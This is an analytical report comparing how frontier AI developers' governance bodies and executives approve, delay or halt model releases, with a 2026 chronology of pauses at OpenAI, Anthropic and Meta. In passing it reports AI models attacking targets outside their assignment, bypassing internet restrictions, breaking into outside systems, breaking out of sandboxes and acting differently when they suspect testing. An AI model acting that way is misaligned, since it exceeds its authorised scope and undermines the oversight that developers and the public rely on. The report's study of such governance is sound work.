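Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 mentions Alphabet's board. Some disputes may reach the board through the escalation procedures, but they could just as well end with Kavukcuoglu or Google's chief executive. According to the GovAI analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks for complying with new laws, but Google DeepMind does not appear to have done so, so there is probably no second document to consult.

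The governance bodies have the right to "review" changes to the framework, which is safest to read as a right to advise. The known chairs also helped write the framework. Google DeepMind listed King among the leaders of the work on version 2.0 and thanked Ibrahim and Legg for substantial contributions. Their expertise presumably improved the text, but having helped write it makes them less independent judges of whether its rules are strict enough.

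Google's internal "governance groups" get most of their evidence from inside the company. In a report to the OECD, Google (2025) wrote that they also periodically receive results from outside groups, which design some of the tests independently. Google commissions such tests only "where appropriate".

Part of the internal evidence comes from a team of about 90 people who assess Gemini's risks, including those from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Google was due to move this team from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that staff worried the team would lose its independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. King, who leads the team, responded that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access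 to DeepMind, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Google said it aimed to bring safety and responsibility teams together and give them more influence.

The move could help because the assessors no longer work for the head of the lab whose models they test. But their new division has to defend Google before governments, and a finding that Gemini is dangerous would make that job harder. They may also learn less from the engineers. Google valued that contact in April 2024, when it moved other responsibility teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). It is unclear whether King still co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council.

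### Do several councils help?

Google (2026) describes its approach to AI governance as "multi-layered", which makes sense for a company of its size. Studying how AI might escape control and checking legal compliance are best done by different people. A council at Google can also question a plan that everyone at DeepMind likes, and compare the lab's models with the products that will use them.

The opposing view is that having several councils spreads responsibility too thinly. Critics of the three lines model have the same worry about extra layers of control. Managers may also take a plan to whichever council is most likely to accept it.

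Which view is right depends largely on how the councils' decisions combine. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three councils has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw in a safety case, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Chance that the flawed safety case passes |
|---|---|
| One council decides alone | 20% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% |
| One approval is enough, and managers may ask all three | 48.8% |

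Review by three councils can be far stronger or much weaker than review by one, depending on whether all three must approve. Requiring all three to approve also means refusing more sound safety cases. If each council has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a sound case, about 27 per cent of sound cases will fail. The benefit of requiring all three would be smaller in practice, because the councils would probably read the same test results and could all make the same mistake if those results were misleading.

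Version 2.0's "and/or" permitted both the strictest rule in the table and the loosest, and version 3.1 does not specify whether more than one body is involved, so the case for several councils depends on internal procedures that Google has not published. The company may not want to amend its framework after every reorganisation, which is a fair reason to leave out the names of committees and chairs. It could still publish whether the approving body is inside or outside DeepMind, whether one refusal is enough to stop a release, and who hears an appeal.

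## The other signatories: named officers, committees and unnamed decision-makers

Microsoft and Meta let senior executives decide whether to release a model with dangerous abilities. Amazon leaves the decision to its "senior leadership", and xAI does not identify a decision-maker. G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, has internal committees that can approve a use of AI or halt a project.

| Company | Version | Body or person | What they may do | Who has the last word |
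|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Framework of February 2025, governance report of October 2025 | Two committees under an Executive Council | Approve frontier uses and AI systems, halt projects | Not stated. The council above the committees has its authority from the chief executive |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Approve or reject a recommendation to deploy | The same officers or delegates |
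| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Chief AI Officer, and Director of Alignment and Risk | Set the risk level and approve deployment | Probably the Chief AI Officer |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "Senior leadership" | Approve safeguards and make the go/no-go decision | "Senior leadership" |
| xAI | June 2026 | Unnamed "risk owners" | Reduce and monitor particular risks | Not stated |

### G42: committees that can approve and halt

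G42 (2025) announced a Frontier AI Governance Board, led by four named people, when it published its framework on 6 February 2025. This board is separate from G42's board of directors. Its job was to oversee compliance, risk assessments and safeguards, and the safest reading is that its role was advisory.

Eight months later, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) described committees with clearer powers. The Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee evaluates and approves frontier, sensitive and high-risk uses of AI before deployment. The Review Committee evaluates AI products and systems before development and before deployment, and can recommend changes, request more safeguards or, "in extreme cases, halt AI projects". An Executive Council sets priorities for both committees and gives final approval to policies.

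The first committee has probably replaced the Governance Board, since their names and duties overlap, but G42's online summary of the framework still describes the board.

On paper this is a strong arrangement, because it combines a right to approve with a power to halt. Approving uses rather than models also lets the committee treat separately uses that a single decision on a model's release might cover together. For example, if G42 had a model that was good at finding security holes, the committee could let one G42 company use it to test its own defences but refuse to let another sell it to outside customers.

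The two committees' duties overlap because a frontier model offered to customers is both a sensitive use and an AI product. If one committee approved such a model and the other wanted to halt it, the halt would presumably take precedence, but G42's description of the committees has no rule for this. It also doesn't specify who decides that a case is "extreme" enough for a halt.

G42 calls the Review Committee independent and free of conflicts of interest with any team in the group. That may be true of the product teams, but the Executive Council, which oversees roles and reporting lines, gets its authority from the group's chief executive, who could presumably overrule the committees or change their powers. The Council also reports to G42's board of directors and can make recommendations to it, so a dispute with the chief executive can reach the directors, though G42 does not promise that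 every such dispute will.

It is also unclear how much the new bodies had done by the time G42 described them. The company had planned to set up its governance structures in the first six months of the framework's rollout. In October 2025 it wrote that the Executive Council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the Council had not yet started work.

The committees belong to a general programme for responsible AI, so they also deal with privacy, discrimination and buying software from suppliers. This gives them regular practice in refusing or changing projects. It may also mean that ordinary products fill their agendas and that their members know more about data protection than about biological weapons.

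### Microsoft: approval by line management

At Microsoft, the decision stays in the ordinary management hierarchy. Suppose the company trains a model that could help a moderately skilled attacker shut down a power grid. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first test the model's general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, several times during training and again before deployment. Strong results lead to a deeper assessment, which rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger Microsoft tracks.

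The model in this example would rate high for cyberattacks, so staff would have to add safeguards and retest it until the rating fell to medium or low. They would then send both sets of ratings to the Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, with a recommendation to deploy.

The recommendation must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation make secure deployment possible. The officers or delegates then make "the final decision". They must also judge whether the recommendation reflects "a good faith attempt" to find out what the model can do and to reduce the risks. The other frameworks rarely require decision-makers to question the honesty of the evidence in this way.

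Executives who run a governance programme are better placed to refuse approval than executives who run the product, unless they do both jobs. But Microsoft does not name the officers or bar them from having commercial duties. It sets no minimum rank for a delegate, so a fairly junior manager could make the decision. It also does not say what happens if the officers disagree, or require a record when they reject the advice of the staff who tested the model.

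The ratings limit what the officers may approve. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, and it does not make the pause depend on what competitors do. Several other developers have dropped or qualified such promises.

Competitors' models can still affect the outcome through the rating. When staff rate a model, they may consider how much it adds to the help attackers can already get, including from models whose weights anyone can download. If a rival released the weights of an equally capable hacking model, Microsoft's staff could give their own model a lower risk rating. The officers would then receive a model rated medium-risk and would not have to settle a difficult argument about competitors.

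The ratings also cover only some of the dangers on Microsoft's list. In February 2026 the company added loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it has not yet defined what a high or critical rating would mean for either. Until it does, no defined rating would oblige staff to add safeguards to a model that showed signs of evading human control and bring it to the officers.

#### Who checks the officers

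Microsoft subjects its framework to "independent internal audit and board oversight". Internal audit is the third line of defence that Schuett found missing at most frontier developers. Auditors could discover that delegates had approved models on weak evidence, and the directors could then act. But neither group has to approve a release, and Microsoft does not promise to tell the board about each risky model.

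Microsoft also has a central process that checks before release whether teams have dealt with the risks, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The process applies to AI products generally, so a model that never reaches the Executive Officers should still get some review.

The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. Natasha Crampton holds that post, as Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) shows. Microsoft also promises to publish material changes within 30 days and includes a change log. The log for February 2026 records that Microsoft "adjusted" how often it updates the framework and repeats its deeper assessments, but not whether it now does so more or less often.

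### Meta: two officers and two accounts of who approves

On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "more rigorous". The new framework is much clearer than most about who does the work. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of evaluating models and reducing their risks, and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries it out.

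The two executives first assign a risk level based on tests of the model without safeguards. This level determines which protections the model needs. After adding the protections, staff estimate the residual risk, and the relevant teams review the estimate.

Meta gives two accounts of who grants final approval. In the description of the process, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director may approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In the section on accountability, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval after consultation with the relevant teams.

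The difference matters most when the Chief AI Officer is absent or hesitant. Under the first account the Director could approve the launch alone, while under the second the model would have to wait. Although the Director's title suggests a check on management, under both accounts the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the role, can approve a launch over the Director's objection.

Meta's Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk work. This closely matches the Seoul commitment, but Meta gives no figures, and the Chief AI Officer controls the budget while also being responsible for the launches the Director may want to delay.

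Meta counts internal use as a kind of deployment, so the approval rule seems to apply to it too. The rule matters more at Meta than at a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because Meta sometimes releases a model's weights to the public and cannot withdraw the model once other people have copied them. A committee that could halt a release but had no right to approve it beforehand would be of little use in such cases.

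It is less clear who decides whether development continues. Meta's earlier framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical level if Meta could not reduce the risk. Under version 2, Meta will continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Both rules can lead to a halt, but the new one requires someone to decide what is acceptable, and the governance section assigns the two executives only the job of approving deployment.

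Other parts of Meta provide some protection. Every new launch must go through a company-wide risk review, an internal governance team periodically checks how product teams manage risk, and the board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance. The risk review could in practice stop a launch, but Meta does not say who runs it or whether the Chief AI Officer can overrule it.

In April, Meta was still developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of its framework confidentially or anonymously. All reports will eventually go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director and the internal governance team, even if the complaint is about the Chief AI Officer. In the equivalent case, Anthropic staff can report to a board member.

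### Amazon: a decision by "senior leadership"

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* requires the team that tests a model to report any breach of a capability threshold to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. The framework is vague about who acts on the report. "Senior leadership" then reviews the plan for safeguards, approves the safeguards, and considers the evidence that they work as part of a "go/no-go decision".

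Sending the report to three people makes it harder for one executive to suppress. The head of model development has an obvious interest in a launch, while the Chief Security Officer and the lawyer have less to gain and more to lose if something goes wrong. But receiving the report does not by itself give them a say in the decision. "Senior leadership" could mean these three people acting together, the senior vice president alone, or the chief executive. If it meant the senior vice president alone, the Chief Security Officer's objection would have no formal effect.

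Amazon must report a model's results to the Chief Security Officer only when the model exceeds a threshold. It reviews other results during its ordinary launch process, so under this rule the officer might never see results from a model that fell just short of the threshold.

Amazon also ties its main promise to public release. This fits biological weapons and cyberattacks by outsiders better than it fits the framework's third danger, AI that can replace human researchers and build more powerful models. A company could use such a model internally without selling it to anyone. METR found a commitment to halt deployment in Amazon's framework but none to halt development.

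Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year, but the February 2025 version still appears to be the latest. Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon has reviewed it and decided to keep it unchanged.

### xAI: risk owners without a final decision-maker

xAI makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for serious incidents. In principle this is a good way to prevent everyone from assuming that somebody else is dealing with a problem. A person who works only on cyberattacks can also learn more about them than a committee that meets once a month.

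xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, does not identify the owners by name or job title, or give them a power to stop a launch. The governance section is two sentences long. xAI writes there that it maintains internal structures designed to meet the law and carries out legal and compliance reviews.

Under the rule these people would apply, xAI will develop, release or use a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". This covers training as well as release, so it goes further than Amazon's promise. But the rule does not specify who decides. If the owner for cyberattacks wanted another two months of tests and the owner for biological weapons was satisfied, it would be unclear from xAI's text whether the launch could go ahead. xAI also says that the overall risk must be acceptable, but it does not assign anyone to add up several moderate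 risks.

The previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, also required risk owners to conduct periodic audits to enforce the framework. Employees could anonymously report that the company was not following it, with protection from retaliation. The June text still mentions escalation by employees and anonymous reporting channels in its passages on incidents and monitoring, but it no longer includes the audits or the specific promise of protection for staff who report a breach of the framework.

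xAI also removed its numerical limits. In December a model could go out only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The honesty limit was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would have passed. Even so, a number can do part of a governance body's work, because staff can see when a model fails and an executive has to break a visible rule to release it. Without the numbers, more depends on the judgement of whoever makes the decision.

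The June version improves on the earlier one by covering harmful manipulation and requiring a full risk assessment of frontier models at least once a year. It also drops a passage that allowed the release of a model if its expected benefits outweighed the risks shown by a particular test. These changes don't identify the decision-makers a worried employee would need to persuade.

### Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia

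METR's December 2025 comparison counts "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight as an accountability provision. It credits all four of these companies with such a provision, but that could mean anything from a regular report to a right of veto.

The comparison is more informative about the rules each company's governance body could enforce. Magic and Nvidia had conditions for halting development but not deployment, and Naver had the reverse. Cohere had neither, so a committee there could advise against a launch but could not cite a published condition requiring the company to stop.

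Among these companies, only Magic, which makes AI for programming, had capability thresholds by METR's count. A threshold often determines when a governance body hears about a model, as it does at Amazon. Without one, a company needs another way to alert the body, such as a review of every launch. This can work well and may catch dangers that nobody defined in advance, but it also gives managers more freedom to treat a worrying model as routine.

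### Signatories without a framework

Of the eight signatories without a comparable framework in December 2025, only IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR lists separately. The other six were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax.

Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, and Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The others' position since December 2025 is uncertain.

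A company without a framework may still have an internal safety body. Mistral's managers, for example, may meet before every launch, and one of them may have a veto. A company that has stopped building frontier models also has little reason to write a framework.

METR describes IBM's text as a summary of existing practices, not a framework "for managing severe AI risks". The summary is evidence that IBM governs AI, but not that a particular person at IBM must approve a model with dangerous abilities. A company can have experienced people and well-run committees for bias, privacy and legal compliance without having decided what to do if a model can help someone make a weapon.

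Samsung's document covers only on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product. These are usually much smaller than the largest models in data centres, so a body that reviews them may never have had to consider the risks the Seoul commitments mainly addressed. It is unclear whether the same people would review a much larger model if Samsung trained one for its servers.

The safest assumption is that the chief executive decides at all eight companies. Outsiders cannot tell what a safety officer at any of them is authorized to do, and an employee who objects to a launch has no published rule to cite.

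### When one executive decides

A small company may have good reasons to leave the decision to one person. In a start-up with 40 employees whose chief executive also leads the research, a safety committee would be made up of people the chief executive hired and can dismiss, and most of them would have worked on the model. Like the product managers on the invented committee, they might vote for what their boss wanted, and the committee would then make the decision look more independent than it was.

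Giving the decision to one executive at least shows who actually holds power, so everyone knows whom to warn and whom to blame. One person can also withdraw a dangerous model within minutes, without gathering a quorum. Moving the decision to a start-up's board could lead to worse decisions, because directors are often investors with little technical knowledge.

When the chief executive decides alone, nobody else has a duty to check whether they have misread a test. There may be no record that anyone disagreed, so even an honest investigation after an accident would have trouble finding out what the company knew. The arrangement also depends on one person's character and can change suddenly if that person leaves.

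Commercial pressure may also be greater in a small company. Microsoft can postpone a model because it earns money from other products, but a start-up with six months of cash left may have to launch or close. A second opinion would be most valuable then, but the chief executive, who may own much of the company, would also have the strongest reason not to ask for one.

Some protections require little effort. The chief executive can write down the reasons for each decision before the launch. The staff who run the tests can send their results to a director at the same time as to the chief executive. The company can let a second person, such as the head of security, delay a launch for two weeks but not approve one. The chief executive would still make the final decision, but only after hearing any objection and with a director informed of the test results.

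Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all have enough people for a separate check. Microsoft at least has internal audit and its board oversee the executives who decide, and Meta has a governance team and a mandatory launch review. Amazon's framework mentions neither its board nor internal audit. Amazon could create a check by adding one sentence that requires its Chief Security Officer, who already receives the report on any model that exceeds a threshold, to consent to the launch.

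## What is known of how these bodies have decided

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each paused training or delayed a model on safety grounds in 2026. They mostly announced these decisions in the name of the company or its chief executive, so outsiders know more about the decisions than about which officer or committee made them.

The best evidence that a governance body has delayed a launch is still Zico Kolter's May 2026 testimony about delays requested by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Opposing lawyers could question him, which makes his account more reliable than a company announcement, but he chaired the committee and had a reason to present it as effective. His testimony also came before OpenAI's hardest decisions of the year, in August and September.

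### GPT-4 in India

An older case shows how a company can bypass a safety body without overruling it. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI staff believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had learned of the missing approval secondhand, and Microsoft disputed his account when Roose first published it.

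In *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal also reported that Microsoft had skipped the review. According to her, OpenAI's directors learned of this only when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

If these accounts are right, nobody asked the joint board to approve the test, so it had no chance to refuse. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to prevent a wider release once it learned of the test. The board's right to approve was therefore not enough to prevent the test, and it either lacked the power to halt the wider release or chose not to use it.

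Each company now has its own framework and decision-makers. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, and the framework would also cover a trial in one country if the model were capable enough. But nobody has to tell the SSC when management rejects the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the committee could miss a dispute much as the directors missed the test in India.

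### The main decisions of 2026

| Date | Decision | Who made it public | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic limits its Mythos-class models to selected partners | Dario Amodei gave his reasons in October | The date of the general release |
| 7 August and 1 September | OpenAI treats Astra as possibly, then definitely, Critical for cyberattacks | OpenAI | A UK government institute tested the model |
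| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training | OpenAI | The incident that came before the pause |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause in some training | Anthropic | No known confirmation |
| 15 September | Meta is reported to have delayed a Muse model | Mark Zuckerberg | No known confirmation |
| About 25 September | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models | OpenAI | No known confirmation, and press accounts differ on the cause |
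| 28 September | OpenAI is reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal | Newspaper reporting |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses a delay in training its next model | Anthropic, then Amodei | No outsider is known to have seen the original schedule |
| 10 November | Anthropic determines that it has met its threshold for automated AI research | Anthropic | METR had found it plausible that the company had already met the threshold |

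As far as is publicly known, no governance body forced any of these decisions.

### OpenAI: Astra and the pauses

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work on the model where that work did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began to release the model to selected customers, but reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

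This broadly fits OpenAI's rule that work on a Critical model must wait for adequate safeguards. OpenAI was more cautious in restricting some work before it had a definite result. The two days between designation and release suggest that staff had prepared the safeguards during August and that OpenAI confirmed the designation when nearly ready to launch.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) should have assessed the evidence and made a recommendation. It isn't clear what it recommended, or whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had to approve the release. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported that, in a simulation, a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber protections switched off sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). This finding supports OpenAI's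 view that the model was dangerous, but doesn't show who at OpenAI made the decision.

In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. These steps followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which METR investigated independently. The SSC oversaw the investigation, but that doesn't show that the committee ordered the pause.

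The SSC's power over training is uncertain, so it matters who decided on the August pauses. If the committee required them, its right of approval covers more than halting releases, but if management acted alone, the pauses are not evidence of how much authority the committee has.

In September, OpenAI paused further training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an incident on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), while the Associated Press linked it to incidents during the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). If the Associated Press is right, the pause came some weeks after the incidents, which raises the question of when the SSC heard about them.

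The SSC can halt a release, so the clearest test of its known powers would be GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The SSC may have refused the launch, but Altman could also have cancelled it himself after reading the test results, or accepted a recommendation from the SAG to wait.

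### Meta and Google

Zuckerberg mentioned the delay to the Muse model while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay helped his argument because it suggested that Meta could hold back a model on its own when necessary. Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer approves deployments, but it isn't clear whether that officer withheld approval, the Director of Alignment and Risk objected, or Zuckerberg intervened. If Zuckerberg imposed the delay himself, that would be compatible with the framework but would not be evidence that either officer could have stopped him from launching.

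Google's three councils are not publicly known to have refused or delayed anything, or to have played any role in responding to an incident during testing. Google stopped naming the councils in its framework in 2025, so even a decision it attributed to its "governance function" would be hard to trace to one of them.

### Anthropic's restraint before November

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. In between, it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Amodei gave this account in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted. He wrote that the delay probably lost Anthropic much of its several-month lead over competitors.

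Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must approve relevant deployment decisions, so the officer should have had a say in both the limited and general releases. Amodei presented the delay as the company's choice. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave something up by holding back, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced it to do so.

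In February Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a member of its board publicly defended the change and wrote of replacing a policy of "tying [ourselves] to the mast" with more flexible responses. The board has to approve changes to the policy, so this loosening of a restriction on the company is one of the few decisions in which a governance body's part is fairly clear.

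Anthropic had earlier changed its rules after falling short of them. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, but extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, and began to track the missing techniques. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing small failures that outsiders would probably have missed. But when a company relaxes a deadline after missing it, even for a good reason, its safety officer has less to enforce.

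After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company reported these measures on 31 August 2026 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It isn't clear whether its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) ordered them or approved them.

Anthropic first told Congress, in a letter, that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back. Calvin criticized the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. The explanation matters because the duty to tell the board promptly may not apply if staff classify an incident as a technical error rather than a breach of the policy.

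### Who decided that Anthropic had met its research threshold?

The decision of 10 November has the most detailed public record. It concerns the threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace at which AI abilities improve doubles, automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend is likely to accelerate further.

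Doubling here means the company makes as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. It doesn't mean that researchers become twice as productive. The company can meet the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

Anthropic's public position changed over nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot's help, quotes most of the wording from Anthropic's documents.

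| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Statement on Claude Opus 4.6 | The model does not cross the threshold then in force, but this is increasingly hard to rule out |
| August | Risk Report | Progress has accelerated by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
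| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects and its overall rate of progress |

The last two rows are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz nevertheless objects to the judgement about the model. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, but Mowshowitz considers Mythos 5.2 close enough in ability that Anthropic could not confidently exclude it.

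Anthropic writes that "we" made the determination. Under the policy, the RSO interprets the rules and would be the natural person to make it, perhaps with the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would not normally have to approve it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November, so investors who read the second amendment to a prospectus learned of the determination before most of the public did.

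The board was probably aware of the determination, because US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign the registration statement for a share sale, and makes them liable for serious errors in it. Directors often authorise an executive to sign amendments for them, so a signed amendment doesn't prove that they discussed the new wording. Even if they did, they may have checked whether the disclosure was accurate without deciding whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

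The Financial Times reported on the eve of the share sale that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish technology site. Activation mainly brings more monitoring and reporting, rather than an emergency stop. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems inside the company, pursue ambitious security research and test systematically for misalignment. It also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

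Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, relaying Gizmodo's reporting, describes the determination as a reassessment of the risks from future systems. The determination doesn't mean that Anthropic has a model that can improve itself without people.

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced the announcement, but does not establish that it did. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than the review and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential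 RSI in 2027*.

But Anthropic had already written on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold. Because it had the right to remove confidential information from METR's review, it presumably knew the findings before publication, and they may have influenced the earlier wording too. Anthropic could equally have reached the same conclusion from its own data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. The dates alone therefore don't show whether METR, the RSO or someone else changed the company's mind.

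### The delay to Anthropic's next model

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei revealed in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company was using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to build computing systems that better protect its models' weights. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no particular safety or security risk had caused it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

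*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, saying it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The decision therefore could not have been a response to the determination of 10 November, though the same worries may have led to both.

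It is also unclear whether the policy required the delay, since Anthropic's promises to delay a model apply only in certain circumstances. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Such a voluntary pause doesn't depend on the board or the LTBT. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the steps Anthropic has taken as voluntary and unilateral.

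Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. The author still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also continued to sell new products, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The pause in general releases applies to some newer models until Anthropic has better protections against misuse.

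Outsiders know a little more about the November release than about the delay. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that the model suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The people who approved the release accepted that uncertainty. The RSO should have been one of them, but the outside testing doesn't confirm this.

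Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. This rule addresses internal use, where most governance bodies have weak powers. But someone has to decide whether a project is mainly safety research or also makes models more capable, and a team that wants to avoid the wait would prefer to call its project safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already had a section on a review process before internal deployment, and that decision could fit naturally into the review.

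### What a pause or a missing veto can show

A company may pause a launch because its safety committee refused to approve it, because its lawyers worried about lawsuits, or because its engineers needed time to fix a fault that would have annoyed customers anyway. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, according to a Techkoll headline, less than two months after reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Its executives may have found it easier to drop GPT-6.1 because a better model was nearly ready.

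A pause is only weak evidence that a developer has a safety committee strong enough to stop a launch, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all developers have such a committee. When a model looks dangerous, those developers pause nine times in ten, and the others pause six times in ten because their executives also fear an accident. Of the developers that pause, 60 per cent would then have a strong committee, so seeing a pause should raise an outsider's estimate only from 50 to 60 per cent.

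The absence of a known veto is even weaker evidence of how strong a committee is. A strong committee may rarely need to refuse anything, because staff who expect a refusal will improve a plan before they submit it. According to Kolter, the SSC's questions alone had delayed some models. Companies also have little reason to publish a refusal. If a strong committee's veto became public in one year out of twenty, and a weak committee never issued one, a year without a known veto would lower the estimated probability that a committee is strong from 50 per cent to about 49.

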